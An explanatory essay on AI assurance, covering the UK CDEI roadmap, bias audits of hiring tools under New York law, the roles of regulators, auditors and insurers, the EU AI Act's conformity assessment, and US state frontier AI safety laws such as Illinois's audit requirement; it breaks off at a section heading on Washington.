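# AI assurance as a shared task: the roles of regulators, assurance firms, professional bodies, insurers, academics and industry

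## What is AI assurance, and who takes part in it?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of an AI system, or of the organisation responsible for it. It covers systems ranging from software that ranks job applicants to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Engineers at the companies that build these systems share the work with outside auditors, government inspectors and university researchers. Each group depends on information, rules or methods that the others supply. The term comes from accountancy, where an auditor examines a company's books so that investors who never see them can rely on the published figures. Cyber security and quality management adopted it later, and since 2020 UK government bodies have applied it to AI.

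The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations new to the subject, explains the three activities. Measuring means gathering data on how a system works, along with documents about its design and management. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for example against a benchmark in a standard. Communicating means getting the findings to the people who need them, through a report, a dashboard or eventually a certificate. This last step is easy to overlook, but a hospital that cannot see or understand a developer's excellent test results is no better placed to decide whether to buy the system.

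### Trust and trustworthiness

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which advised the UK government on data and AI, based its account of assurance on the difference between trust and trustworthiness. People trust a system when they are willing to rely on it, and the system is trustworthy when it deserves that reliance. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) uses the term "justified trust" for trust in a trustworthy system. In a shorter version published the same day, CDEI cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust.

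People can trust an AI system too much or too little. An employer who relies on a screening tool that wrongly rejects good candidates from one ethnic group has misplaced trust, and those candidates are harmed. A hospital that refuses to use an accurate tool for reading scans shows unjustified mistrust, and its patients lose the benefit. CDEI points out that a country can have both problems at once.

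The fourth combination is distrust of a system that deserves distrust, and assurance succeeds as much by producing this as by producing justified trust. An honest audit of a bad tool should put buyers off. UK policy documents give this less attention than they could. The ministerial foreword to the roadmap, for example, refers to trust that "will drive AI adoption". Misplaced trust can also occur under a long-established system of checks. CDEI gives the examples of Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to display false emissions figures in testing, and of credit rating agencies, which gave their highest rating to mortgage securities that turned out to be nearly worthless in the 2008 financial crisis.

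### Regulation, evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Regulation sets rules, and assurance produces information about whether organisations follow them. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a form of assurance, a yearly "bias audit", for automated tools that substantially assist or replace decisions on hiring and promotion. A company can also buy assurance that the law doesn't require, perhaps because its customers ask for it.

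Evaluation is the middle step of assurance, and in AI it usually means testing. For example, a developer might evaluate a chatbot by asking it a thousand medical questions and counting the wrong answers. Outsiders gain assurance only when someone reports the result in a form they have reason to rely on.

The remaining terms have agreed international definitions, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish in *Conformity assessment* (2020). In an audit, someone gathers information about a thing and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the thing meets requirements set beforehand. For example, an auditor might compare a bank's handling of customer data in its lending model with data protection law. Certification is an independent body's statement that the thing does meet the requirements, for instance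 that a company's procedures for managing AI meet the standard ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation is a formal statement that a certifier is itself competent, impartial and consistent, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is one body that issues it. "Conformity assessment" covers all of these, together with testing and inspection. Buyers of certificates may miss ISO/IEC's caution that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any legal guarantee.

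Everyday usage is looser, especially for "audit". CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of work that share the word. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard, and CDEI considered independent third parties essential for it. Risk assurance examines open-ended questions about how a system behaves, and outsiders can contribute expertise but need not be independent. CDEI classed bias audits as risk assurance because they descend from discrimination experiments in which researchers send out two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compare the responses. New York's law doesn't fit this division, because it requires an independent auditor for a bias audit. The UK government's *BABL AI* case study describes one firm's audits under that law as compliance audits,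 certifications and bias audits all at once. The label is therefore less informative than a description of what the auditor compared with what.

### The five elements, applied to a hiring tool

Accountants have the clearest list of what a piece of assurance work must contain: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. An audit of Harver's hiring platform illustrates all five elements. The platform scores candidates on personality, cognitive ability and job skills, and recommends those who reach a threshold. BABL AI, a firm in Iowa City, carried out the audit and reported its findings in its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025).

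The three parties are the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. Harver is responsible for the information, and BABL AI is the practitioner. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) states in *The five elements* that an engagement qualifies only if at least one intended user is someone other than the responsible party. Here the intended users include the employers that buy the platform. Their job applicants are also intended users, because the New York law requires employers to publish a summary of the audit.

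The subject matter must be something that different people could measure consistently. In this case it is narrower than the phrase "bias audit" suggests, because Harver, not BABL AI, tested the platform for bias. Harver ran the tests in October 2025 on data from April and May, and BABL AI audited Harver's claims about them. BABL AI also audited who at Harver is responsible for the risk of bias and how the company had assessed that risk.

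Criteria are the benchmarks, and ICAEW wants them relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. BABL AI acknowledged that auditors of algorithms have no generally accepted standards, so it worked from criteria written specifically for the New York law. One of them obliges the company to calculate an impact ratio for each gender and racial group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

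Harver's platform recommended 92.6 per cent of 95 men and 85.0 per cent of 187 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.918 (0.850 ÷ 0.926). Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The criterion allows such a ratio if the company explains it.

To gather evidence, BABL AI inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed employees and watched parts of the analysis. Accountants ask whether such evidence is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. BABL AI gave Harver a pass in every section. In its opinion, Harver had prepared its testing and results in accordance with the criteria "in all material respects".

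Although the tool passed, one group did fall below the line. Men of two or more races had a ratio of 0.750, but there were only eight of them, too few to show whether the tool is biased. The platform recommended six, and one more recommendation would have raised the ratio to 0.875. The threshold matters more. Employers can set their own, but Harver tested only the 46th percentile (apparently of some wider population, since about 88 per cent of the sample cleared it). When nearly everyone passes, the ratios are bound to stay fairly close to one. An employer with a much stricter cut-off could see larger gaps, and the audit's conclusion does not extend to that employer. BABL AI also states that it did not certify the tool as "bias-free", and the tests left out age, disability and other characteristics.

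The same firm, BABL AI, also audited a candidate-matching model made by Eightfold, another hiring-software company, on a much larger scale. *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), which the trading company Jump Trading hosts on its website, covers some 21 million applications. It excludes another 53 million because nobody recorded the applicant's gender. The table gives scoring rates of 0.599 for men and 0.624 for women, which makes a ratio of 0.960, but the printed ratio is 0.932. Auditors undertake to find *material* misstatements, meaning errors large enough to affect what a user decides. This discrepancy probably would not count, because both ratios are well above 0.8.

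### First, second and third parties

A separate classification sorts checks by who performs them. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the organisation that provides a product carries out first-party assessment, as Harver did when it ran its own tests. Someone with a user's interest in the product, such as an employer trying the platform before buying it, carries out second-party assessment. A third party, which BABL AI claims to be, is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

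Whether an audit is first-party depends on who controls it. A consultant who conducts an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its direction is doing first-party work, even if they come from a prestigious firm. ISO/IEC include regulators that protect consumers among their examples of second parties, because such regulators represent users.

These categories are easy to confuse with the accountants' three parties, which are roles within a single engagement. ICAEW accepts that a company's management can be the responsible party and its board the intended user, in which case only the practitioner is from outside the company. CDEI's early writing adds to the confusion, since its roadmap calls the user of assurance the "second party" and slides by CDEI (2021) say the third party "could even be the developer". Under ISO/IEC's definition, the developer cannot be the third party. This difference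 matters because CDEI itself argued that developers' and vendors' business interests often leave first- and second-party checks too weak to justify trust.

### The map of actors

CDEI's roadmap sorts the participants in AI assurance into four groups. It sets out how each actor helps show that AI is trustworthy and what that actor needs before trusting AI. The roadmap uses "executives" to mean the managers who decide to buy or deploy a system.

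| Group | Actor | Contributes | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | Developers | Proof that they build responsibly and within the rules | Clear standards, regulations and guidance |
| | Executives | Checks on what they buy; reports to boards, users and regulators | Evidence from developers and vendors |
| | Frontline users | Information for the people whom the system affects | An understanding of the system's compliance and expected results |
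| | Affected individuals | Nothing listed | Enough knowledge of how AI affects them to exercise their rights |
| Assurance providers | Independent assurance providers | Collection and assessment of evidence; clear reports | Agreed standards and reliable evidence from clients |
| Independent research and oversight | Research bodies | Research on risks; new assurance methods | Access to industry's systems and documents |
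| | Journalists and activists | Public information and scrutiny | Understandable laws on transparency and disclosure |
| Supporting structures | Governments | Policies that shape the market for assurance | Confidence that AI in their territory complies with the law |
| | Regulators | Tests of compliance; incentives for good practice | A mandate, skills and resources |
| | Standards bodies | Technical standards agreed with industry and academia | Technical soundness and broad consensus |
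| | Professional bodies | Enforcement of good practice and ethics | Oversight of practitioners' knowledge and conduct |
| | Accreditation bodies | Recognition of trustworthy assurance providers | Reliable evidence from the bodies they accredit |

Most entries in the last column are things that a participant in another row has to supply, so a shortage in one place affects others. For example, BABL AI lacks accepted auditing standards, which have to come from standards bodies, so employers and applicants can conclude less from its audit.

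Each row of the table is a role, and one organisation may fill several. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, also audits companies itself. Government makes policy, but it also buys, builds and uses AI, as CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021) notes. The same post describes a structural dispute in the supply chain over who is responsible for AI working properly. Developers say they only make a tool and executives must use it properly, while executives say they only use the tool and developers must make it work.

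Insurers are missing from the table. CDEI said its list was not exhaustive, but the 2024 government guide, which added civil society organisations, also left insurers out. They do appear in *A Field Guide to the AI Assurance Ecosystem* by Resaro, a company that sells AI assurance. Resaro divides the ecosystem into five zones: rule-setters, the builders and deployers of AI, society and research, third-party assurance, and finance and risk. Insurers are in the last zone with investors, and Resaro expects insurers to encourage good controls by tying cover and price to assurance. Resaro also includes courts, trade unions and the "notified bodies" that carry out legally required assessments under EU law. CDEI left the contribution of affected individuals blank, while Resaro says they contribute through elections, complaints and lawsuits.

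### How "ecosystem" entered UK policy

The term "assurance" came into use through work on algorithmic bias. In November 2020 CDEI published a review of bias in policing, recruitment, local government and financial services. CDEI called for "an ecosystem of industry standards and professional services" to help organisations deal with bias, and began a programme of work on AI assurance. Emre Kazim of the assurance firm Holistic AI, whose earlier research fed into the roadmap, recalls in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice* that the researchers worked through explainability, robustness, privacy and bias before settling on "assurance" as the umbrella term.

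Three blog posts followed in April 2021. The first, CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), explained AI assurance by comparing it to the checks behind a supermarket ready meal. The shop and the customer can both trust the meal because other people have applied standards and checks earlier in the supply chain, on farms and in factories. An employer that buys a ready-made recruitment tool needs similar assurance, as do the applicants the tool screens. In its National AI Strategy, the government then committed to publishing a roadmap, which came out on 8 December 2021.

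CDEI wrote there that it had deliberately chosen the word "ecosystem" to describe a network of interdependent roles that "co-evolve" and depend on a balance between competing interests. It also suggested that AI assurance might become an industry like UK cyber security, which had 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019. It gave the UK five years, until December 2026, to develop a "thriving and effective" ecosystem.

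## Why divide the work among many bodies?

The usual argument for dividing assurance among many bodies is that none of them could do the whole job alone. CDEI warned that a system relying too heavily on one participant "might work for a while" but would be unstable. Regulators could not keep up with demand if they did all the checking, and buyers would have little reason to believe the results if developers assessed themselves.

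The argument has five premises. Developers know the most about their systems but profit from a favourable assessment. Regulators have legal authority but too few staff. Private auditors have the staff but depend on clients for their fees. Researchers are independent but lack access to information inside companies. Insurers lose money when AI fails, but only on the losses they cover.

These premises show only that each body is inadequate alone. To conclude that they would do better together, we must also assume that their weaknesses differ, so that one body catches what another misses, and that evidence passes between them.

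### A bank buys an AI agent

Suppose a British bank buys a customer-service chatbot that can look up accounts and take small actions such as refunding a fee. The vendor built the chatbot on another company's general-purpose model. When that company updates the model, the chatbot starts wrongly telling some customers in debt that they can skip a payment without charge. How soon anyone notices depends on what evidence the organisations give one another.

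| From | To | Evidence that should pass | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Vendor | Test results, known weaknesses, notice of updates | The vendor does not retest the agent after the update |
| Vendor | Bank | Tests of the finished agent, its limits, a record of changes | The bank relies on a sales pitch |
| Bank | Auditor | Conversation logs, complaints, rules on missed payments | The auditor reviews the paperwork and misses the false promises |
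| Auditor | Bank and regulator | A report on what the auditor tested, when, and against which criteria | Both take a clean report on the old version as a verdict on the new one |
| Customers | Bank and regulator | Complaints | Staff treat each false promise as a one-off |
| Bank | Regulator | Evidence of compliance, reports of incidents | The regulator cannot warn other banks that use the same agent |
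| Bank and auditor | Insurer | Audit reports, past losses | The insurer guesses at a price or refuses cover |

Resaro's *Five Flows That Make AI Assurance Work* sorts such exchanges into five kinds: the AI supply chain, rules and powers from government, feedback from the public, paid assurance work, and money from investors and insurers. Resaro considers the handoff from developer to deployer one of the most pressing problems, because buyers often cannot verify vendors' claims about quality. Resaro has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells the checks that would help, but banks and other financial firms report much the same problem.

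The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms about their use of AI in 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77 per cent of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI they had developed themselves. For AI from outside suppliers, only 24 per cent did, and 81 per cent relied on the suppliers' assurances and contracts. Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 17 per cent in 2022.

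The bank in the example is also two steps away from the model's developer and may have no contract with it. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues called this problem the "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains as an organisation's limited view of the supply chain beyond its contractual partners.

Even if every document reached the right people, the agent might still make the false promises. The updated model may have done better on all its developer's tests, and the vendor's instructions may be sound, yet the two together can produce the error. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists such interactions among the reasons a risk may stay hidden until the customer uses the system. Someone therefore has to test the finished agent under the bank's own rules, and again after each update.

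A bank can also limit the damage without any evidence from its suppliers. At the digital bank Nubank, AI customer-support agents make no "unconstrained or irrevocable decisions about credit, debt management, or limits", according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026). Nubank keeps audit trails, and where it uses other companies' models, its contracts prohibit those companies from training on its data. Such terms protect the data a bank sends to a supplier, but to learn about the supplier's model, the bank needs terms that oblige the supplier to provide information about it.

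### Do the premises hold?

Developers know less than the argument assumes. The company behind the bank's model knows how it trained the model, but not what the bank charges for a missed payment. The claim about a conflict of interest is easier to support. CDEI observed in 2021 that many assurance services concentrated on whatever most affected the client's reputation, which invited "ethics washing", where clients commission checks selectively to look good. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of nine auditing regimes, cites oil companies' research on climate change and the financial auditors in the Enron scandal as older examples of people who learned a great deal from inside access and did not share it.

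Regulators' shortage of staff is partly a matter of choice. Stein and colleagues estimate that US public bodies employ about 1,800 people to audit aviation and 1,200 to audit medical devices, but fewer than 30 to audit company accounts, where private firms do most of the work. Regulators also have less authority than the premise suggests. British financial regulators supervise banks, but they can oversee banks' suppliers directly only if the Treasury designates them "critical third parties", meaning suppliers whose failure could hit many financial firms at once. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, counts nine so far. They include the cloud businesses of Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly builds AI models, and the oversight covers only specific services. In the United States, the federal banking agencies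 left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes.

Private auditors depend on their clients because clients hire them. Stein and colleagues point out that an auditor has reason to be lenient if the audited company decides whether to rehire it, and reason to be thorough if a public body decides. Private auditors' capacity is also uncertain. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reports early tests of a framework for outside auditors and concludes that companies currently lack incentives to go through such a process. If few companies order audits, assurance firms will not train many auditors.

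Researchers can learn a good deal about AI systems without special access. CDEI credits Joy Buolamwini's research at MIT with uncovering racial and gender bias in AI services from Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, and the US standards agency NIST later did this kind of testing on a larger scale. A researcher could also open an account at the bank, ask the agent about missed payments and find that it makes a false promise. But without the bank's logs, the researcher could not tell how many customers had received the same promise.

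The premise about insurers is right but omits a further weakness. A policy might repay the bank for compensation it owes, but the insurer loses nothing when a customer skips a payment, damages their credit record and never complains. Insurers also rely heavily on certificates and audit reports to set prices, according to Resaro. They can push the bank to get an audit, but they add little evidence of their own.

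### Five tensions and two failures

CDEI named five tensions that people can manage but that do not go away, even in a mature ecosystem:

- Regulators may want specific rules to enforce, while governments hesitate to write them. A premature rule may set the bar too low, and ministers may feel that some questions, such as what counts as fair, are not for the state to settle.
- Governments, regulators, developers and buyers each strike a different balance between reducing risk and encouraging innovation.
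- Developers and the managers who buy from them each want the other to be accountable for the system's decisions.
- Too much openness allows "gaming". If the bank publishes exactly how its agent decides on refunds, customers can learn what to type to get one.
- Organisations that want to seem trustworthy may offer empty explanations, which soothe customers without telling them anything useful.

Dividing the work does not resolve these tensions, and it makes the dispute over accountability worse. A bank can blame a supplier unless it built both the model and the agent itself.

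CDEI attributes the Volkswagen and credit-rating scandals to such tensions, but the two systems failed in different ways. Volkswagen rigged its cars for the test, so an honest and competent tester could follow the procedure and still get the wrong answer. A public body, the US Environmental Protection Agency, uncovered the deception.

In the years before 2008, credit rating agencies rated mortgage securities without accounting for correlated risk, the chance that many borrowers would default together, and financial institutions relied on those ratings. This is the more worrying case for anyone who hopes that more participants will mean more safety. If the vendor, the bank and the insurer all rely on the developer's published test results, three organisations have accepted the model and none of them has examined it. CDEI maintains that such failures are the exception in a well-functioning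 ecosystem, but two cases cannot show how often they happen.

### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

One objection to sharing the work is that it also spreads the blame. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another. People in the industry interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) disagreed about who is accountable. Some were certain that the AI provider was ultimately accountable, whoever had built the parts, while others thought that fragmented development had made accountability less clear.

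Under British financial regulation, firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers. A customer who received a false promise can complain to the bank without knowing who made the model. But the bank may be unable to explain the fault, let alone repair it. In evidence to MPs that UK Parliament published, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England raised a related concern about whether managers understand the models they use, perhaps especially those from third parties.

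*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes holding suppliers accountable alongside the user. Each party's responsibility would depend on its contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. In the example, the developer would answer for failing to announce the update, the vendor for failing to retest the agent, and the bank for failing to act on complaints. This seems better than holding the bank solely responsible, but it works only if contracts or laws set out these duties beforehand and someone keeps records that show who neglected them.

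### Who pays for all the checking?

Overlapping checks cost money, because a developer whose model is used in hundreds of products could face hundreds of requests for the same information. Few small buyers could afford to examine a leading model themselves, and almost half of the firms in the 2026 survey reported ten or fewer AI systems. Public oversight also needs funding, and the UK's financial regulators are asking for views, until 19 January 2027, on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

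*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the underlying model and that businesses and government agencies share the results instead of each attempting an evaluation. This would save a lot of duplicated work, but one mistaken assessment would mislead everyone who relied on it, as in the credit-rating failure. A reasonable compromise is to share the expensive examination of the model and test each finished product separately, with the amount of testing depending on what the product does. CDEI recommends weighing the cost of assurance against the costs of mistrust and misplaced trust. By that measure, an agent that discusses debts deserves more scrutiny than one that gives out branch opening hours.

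### Should a public body run the tests?

Some risks may be too serious to leave to a market of private auditors. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, to find out when governments do the auditing themselves. The regimes covered fields such as aircraft safety, medical software and company accounts. The researchers divided each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it. They also rated how "critical" each field was, based on the potential harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verifying companies' claims and the sensitivity of the information involved.

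Public bodies did more in highly critical industries dominated by a few companies. In aviation, they are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in the most critical tests of advanced AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings or could reveal how to misuse it, for example in a cyberattack. Private firms under public oversight could audit companies' governance and most of their security, and run standard tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. Their version of the objection would therefore change who does what but keep the work divided. It would also leave most of the bank's problem unsolved, because their proposal covers models and the companies that develop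 them, not finished products. A public tester might establish that the model will not help a hacker without ever asking the agent about a missed payment.

The comparison describes what governments do, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether it works. They assume that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the risks. Their ratings also leave AI's position uncertain. They rate each field from 1 to 3 by averaging its criticality with other features such as market concentration. Company accounts score 1.43 and cybersecurity at nuclear plants scores 2.66, while advanced AI falls anywhere between 1.7 and 2.86. At the bottom of that range, AI resembles fields that governments largely leave to private auditors, and at the top it scores higher than nuclear cybersecurity.

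The staffing estimate is just as rough. Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. They scaled staff numbers from other regimes to the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion. Scaling from medical devices gives 100 to 200 staff, from aviation 600 to 900, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000.

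## What do regulators check themselves, and what do they leave to others?

Regulators examine few AI systems themselves. Most laws leave the first check to the company that built or uses the system, and officials step in later, often after a complaint or an accident. This is starting to change for the most advanced models. From 2028 Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers, and a draft bill in the US Congress would place government testers inside the companies.

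### Four arrangements

A regulator can inspect a system directly, using its legal powers to demand documents, data or access. Its staff examine what they receive, and the regulator can then order changes or impose a fine. Regulators have so few inspectors that most companies can expect to go years without a visit.

A cheaper arrangement is compulsory self-assessment. The law lists what a company must check, and the company does the checks itself, keeps a file and often signs a declaration. The requirement applies to every company at once, and the regulator can punish a false declaration. But the regulator may discover a careless assessment only after someone has been harmed.

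Under the third arrangement, the company must hire an outside assessor, as employers in New York City must for a bias audit. How much assurance this adds depends on who may act as assessor, what they examine, and whether the regulator sees the whole report.

In the fourth arrangement, a standards body turns a general legal duty, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into a technical standard with detailed procedures and tests. The regulator then presumes that a company following the standard obeys the law, unless evidence shows otherwise. This arrangement settles how much checking is enough but not who does it, so legislators can combine it with any of the other three. It also leaves many of the hard decisions to the committee that writes the standard.

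### Britain makes most assurance optional

In Britain, existing regulators apply existing laws to AI. Some already rely on outside assessors. For example, a private "approved body" must assess a higher-risk medical device, including software, before the manufacturer can sell it. Four regulators with wide responsibilities for digital services work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose *AI Assurance* (2025) describes where assurance fits into each member's rules.

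The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited organisations that develop or provide AI for recruitment, and found "considerable areas for improvement" in data protection and in how they managed AI risks. These audits were voluntary, so the organisations with most to hide may have declined to take part. During investigations, the ICO has also asked developers or their customers to commission an independent audit. It looks for outside audits and accreditation as evidence of good controls, and some AI developers have obtained certificates under ISO/IEC 27001. That standard covers information security, so a certificate is little help in deciding whether a hiring tool discriminates.

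Ofcom, which regulates online safety and telecoms, relies more on self-assessment. Online services must assess the risk of illegal content, including the risk that their algorithms will spread it, and Ofcom recommends that they consider outside assessments as "enhanced inputs". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) judges firms by the outcomes for consumers and usually lets them decide whether to buy assurance. If it has concerns about a bank, it can order a report from an outside expert, known as a "skilled person", under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can demand a company's data and code, and can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

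The bank whose AI agent wrongly told customers that they could skip a payment could therefore face both the FCA and the CMA. The DRCF gives a similar example, an AI system that quotes inaccurate prices, and notes that consumer law applies even if another company built the system. Yet neither the FCA nor the CMA would normally have required an independent test of the agent before the bank switched it on. If the bank had paid for one anyway, the report might help show that it took care, but the bank would still be responsible for complying.

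Optional assurance creates limited demand. For DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), the four regulators interviewed assurance providers, many of whom said their customers bought assurance mainly for reputation. The providers also saw foreign laws becoming more important and were prioritising the EU's AI Act. They needed to do more work before offering services for Ofcom's online safety rules or the CMA's rules on digital markets. Many wanted both enforceable regulation and agreed standards, because assurance can become box-ticking if regulation doesn't back the standards, and enforcers need standards as a baseline. Assurance firms would profit from more regulation, so their opinion is not neutral. Their decision to build services for European law first is better evidence that legal duties create demand.

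### The EU AI Act uses all four

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job candidates or judging whether someone can repay a loan, and others are built into products that EU safety law already covers. The developer must have each system assessed before selling it, but who may assess it varies.

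| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Date the requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for employment, education, credit, policing, migration and similar uses | The developer, through "internal control" | 2 December 2027 |
| Stand-alone biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
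| AI in medical devices, lifts and other regulated products | Usually the notified body that assesses the product | 2 August 2028 |

Internal control is self-assessment that follows a set procedure and doesn't require any outsider to see the system. The developer reviews its own quality management system, checks its technical documents against the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design matches the documents. The requirements include risk management, suitable data, human oversight, accuracy and cyber security. The developer then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

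A notified body examines the quality system and the technical documents itself, and it can run its own tests. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for a biometric system. When police or immigration authorities will use the biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

A hiring tool like Harver's would go through internal control, which means the seller would itself assess the tool used on an applicant in Paris. New York City's law requires an independent auditor, but the audit covers much less. The bank's customer-service agent would probably not count as high-risk unless it helped decide who gets credit. If it didn't, the Act would mainly require that customers know they are dealing with a machine.

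Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A developer of biometric systems can choose to do its own assessment only if a suitable standard exists, and otherwise someone else must do it.

Delays to these standards helped delay the law's high-risk rules, which were due to apply to stand-alone systems in August 2026 and to AI in products a year later. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the rules were postponed partly so that standards and guidelines would be ready first. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, was in force by the end of July 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the new dates.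 Companies gain time to prepare, but job applicants assessed by hiring tools must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection.

The omnibus did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models, as the news site ComplexDiscovery pointed out. Developers must document all such models. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also test it for serious dangers and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Until harmonised standards exist, developers may show compliance by following a code of practice.

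Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to check developers' work. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model, and can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

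### Three American states ask developers to write their own rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the laws' common template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

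California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also gives them 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In each state, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that none of the three laws lets a member of the public sue for a violation.

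The harms in question are extreme. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A biased hiring tool or a chatbot that misleads people in debt falls far outside this definition.

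The frameworks are a form of self-assessment in which the company also sets many of the criteria. Illinois requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could be dangerous, but the state does not set them. A developer can be fined for breaking its promises, so one that promises little has fewer commitments it could be fined for breaking.

### Illinois adds an auditor

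Campaigners had wanted the California and New York laws to require independent audits too, but only Illinois kept the requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party to audit it every year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

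The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but the Act doesn't set up a licensing system for auditors. It does require them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but BABL AI acknowledged that auditors of algorithms still lack such standards.

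The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, model reports and truthful statements about risk. The Act obliges a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check that too. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. But the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether a model is safe enough, or to repeat the developer's tests. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance by a company whose framework tolerates risks that most experts would reject.

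Auditors will have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can make them read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. In their report, the auditors must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and describe their method. The lead auditor must sign the report.

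The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can request access to the report, but the Act allows redactions there too, for reasons such as trade secrets, cyber security and public safety. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. So the state has made the audit compulsory without clearly securing a right to read all of the report. This is a serious weakness, because a regulator cannot easily judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing the redacted text.

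The penalty for skipping the audit or breaching the framework is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first fine could reach 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, but it would be trivial for the largest developers, who may worry more about the published findings. Illinois has at least dealt with the cost of its own oversight by requiring the large developers to share the cost of administering the Act.

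### Washington tests models by agreement

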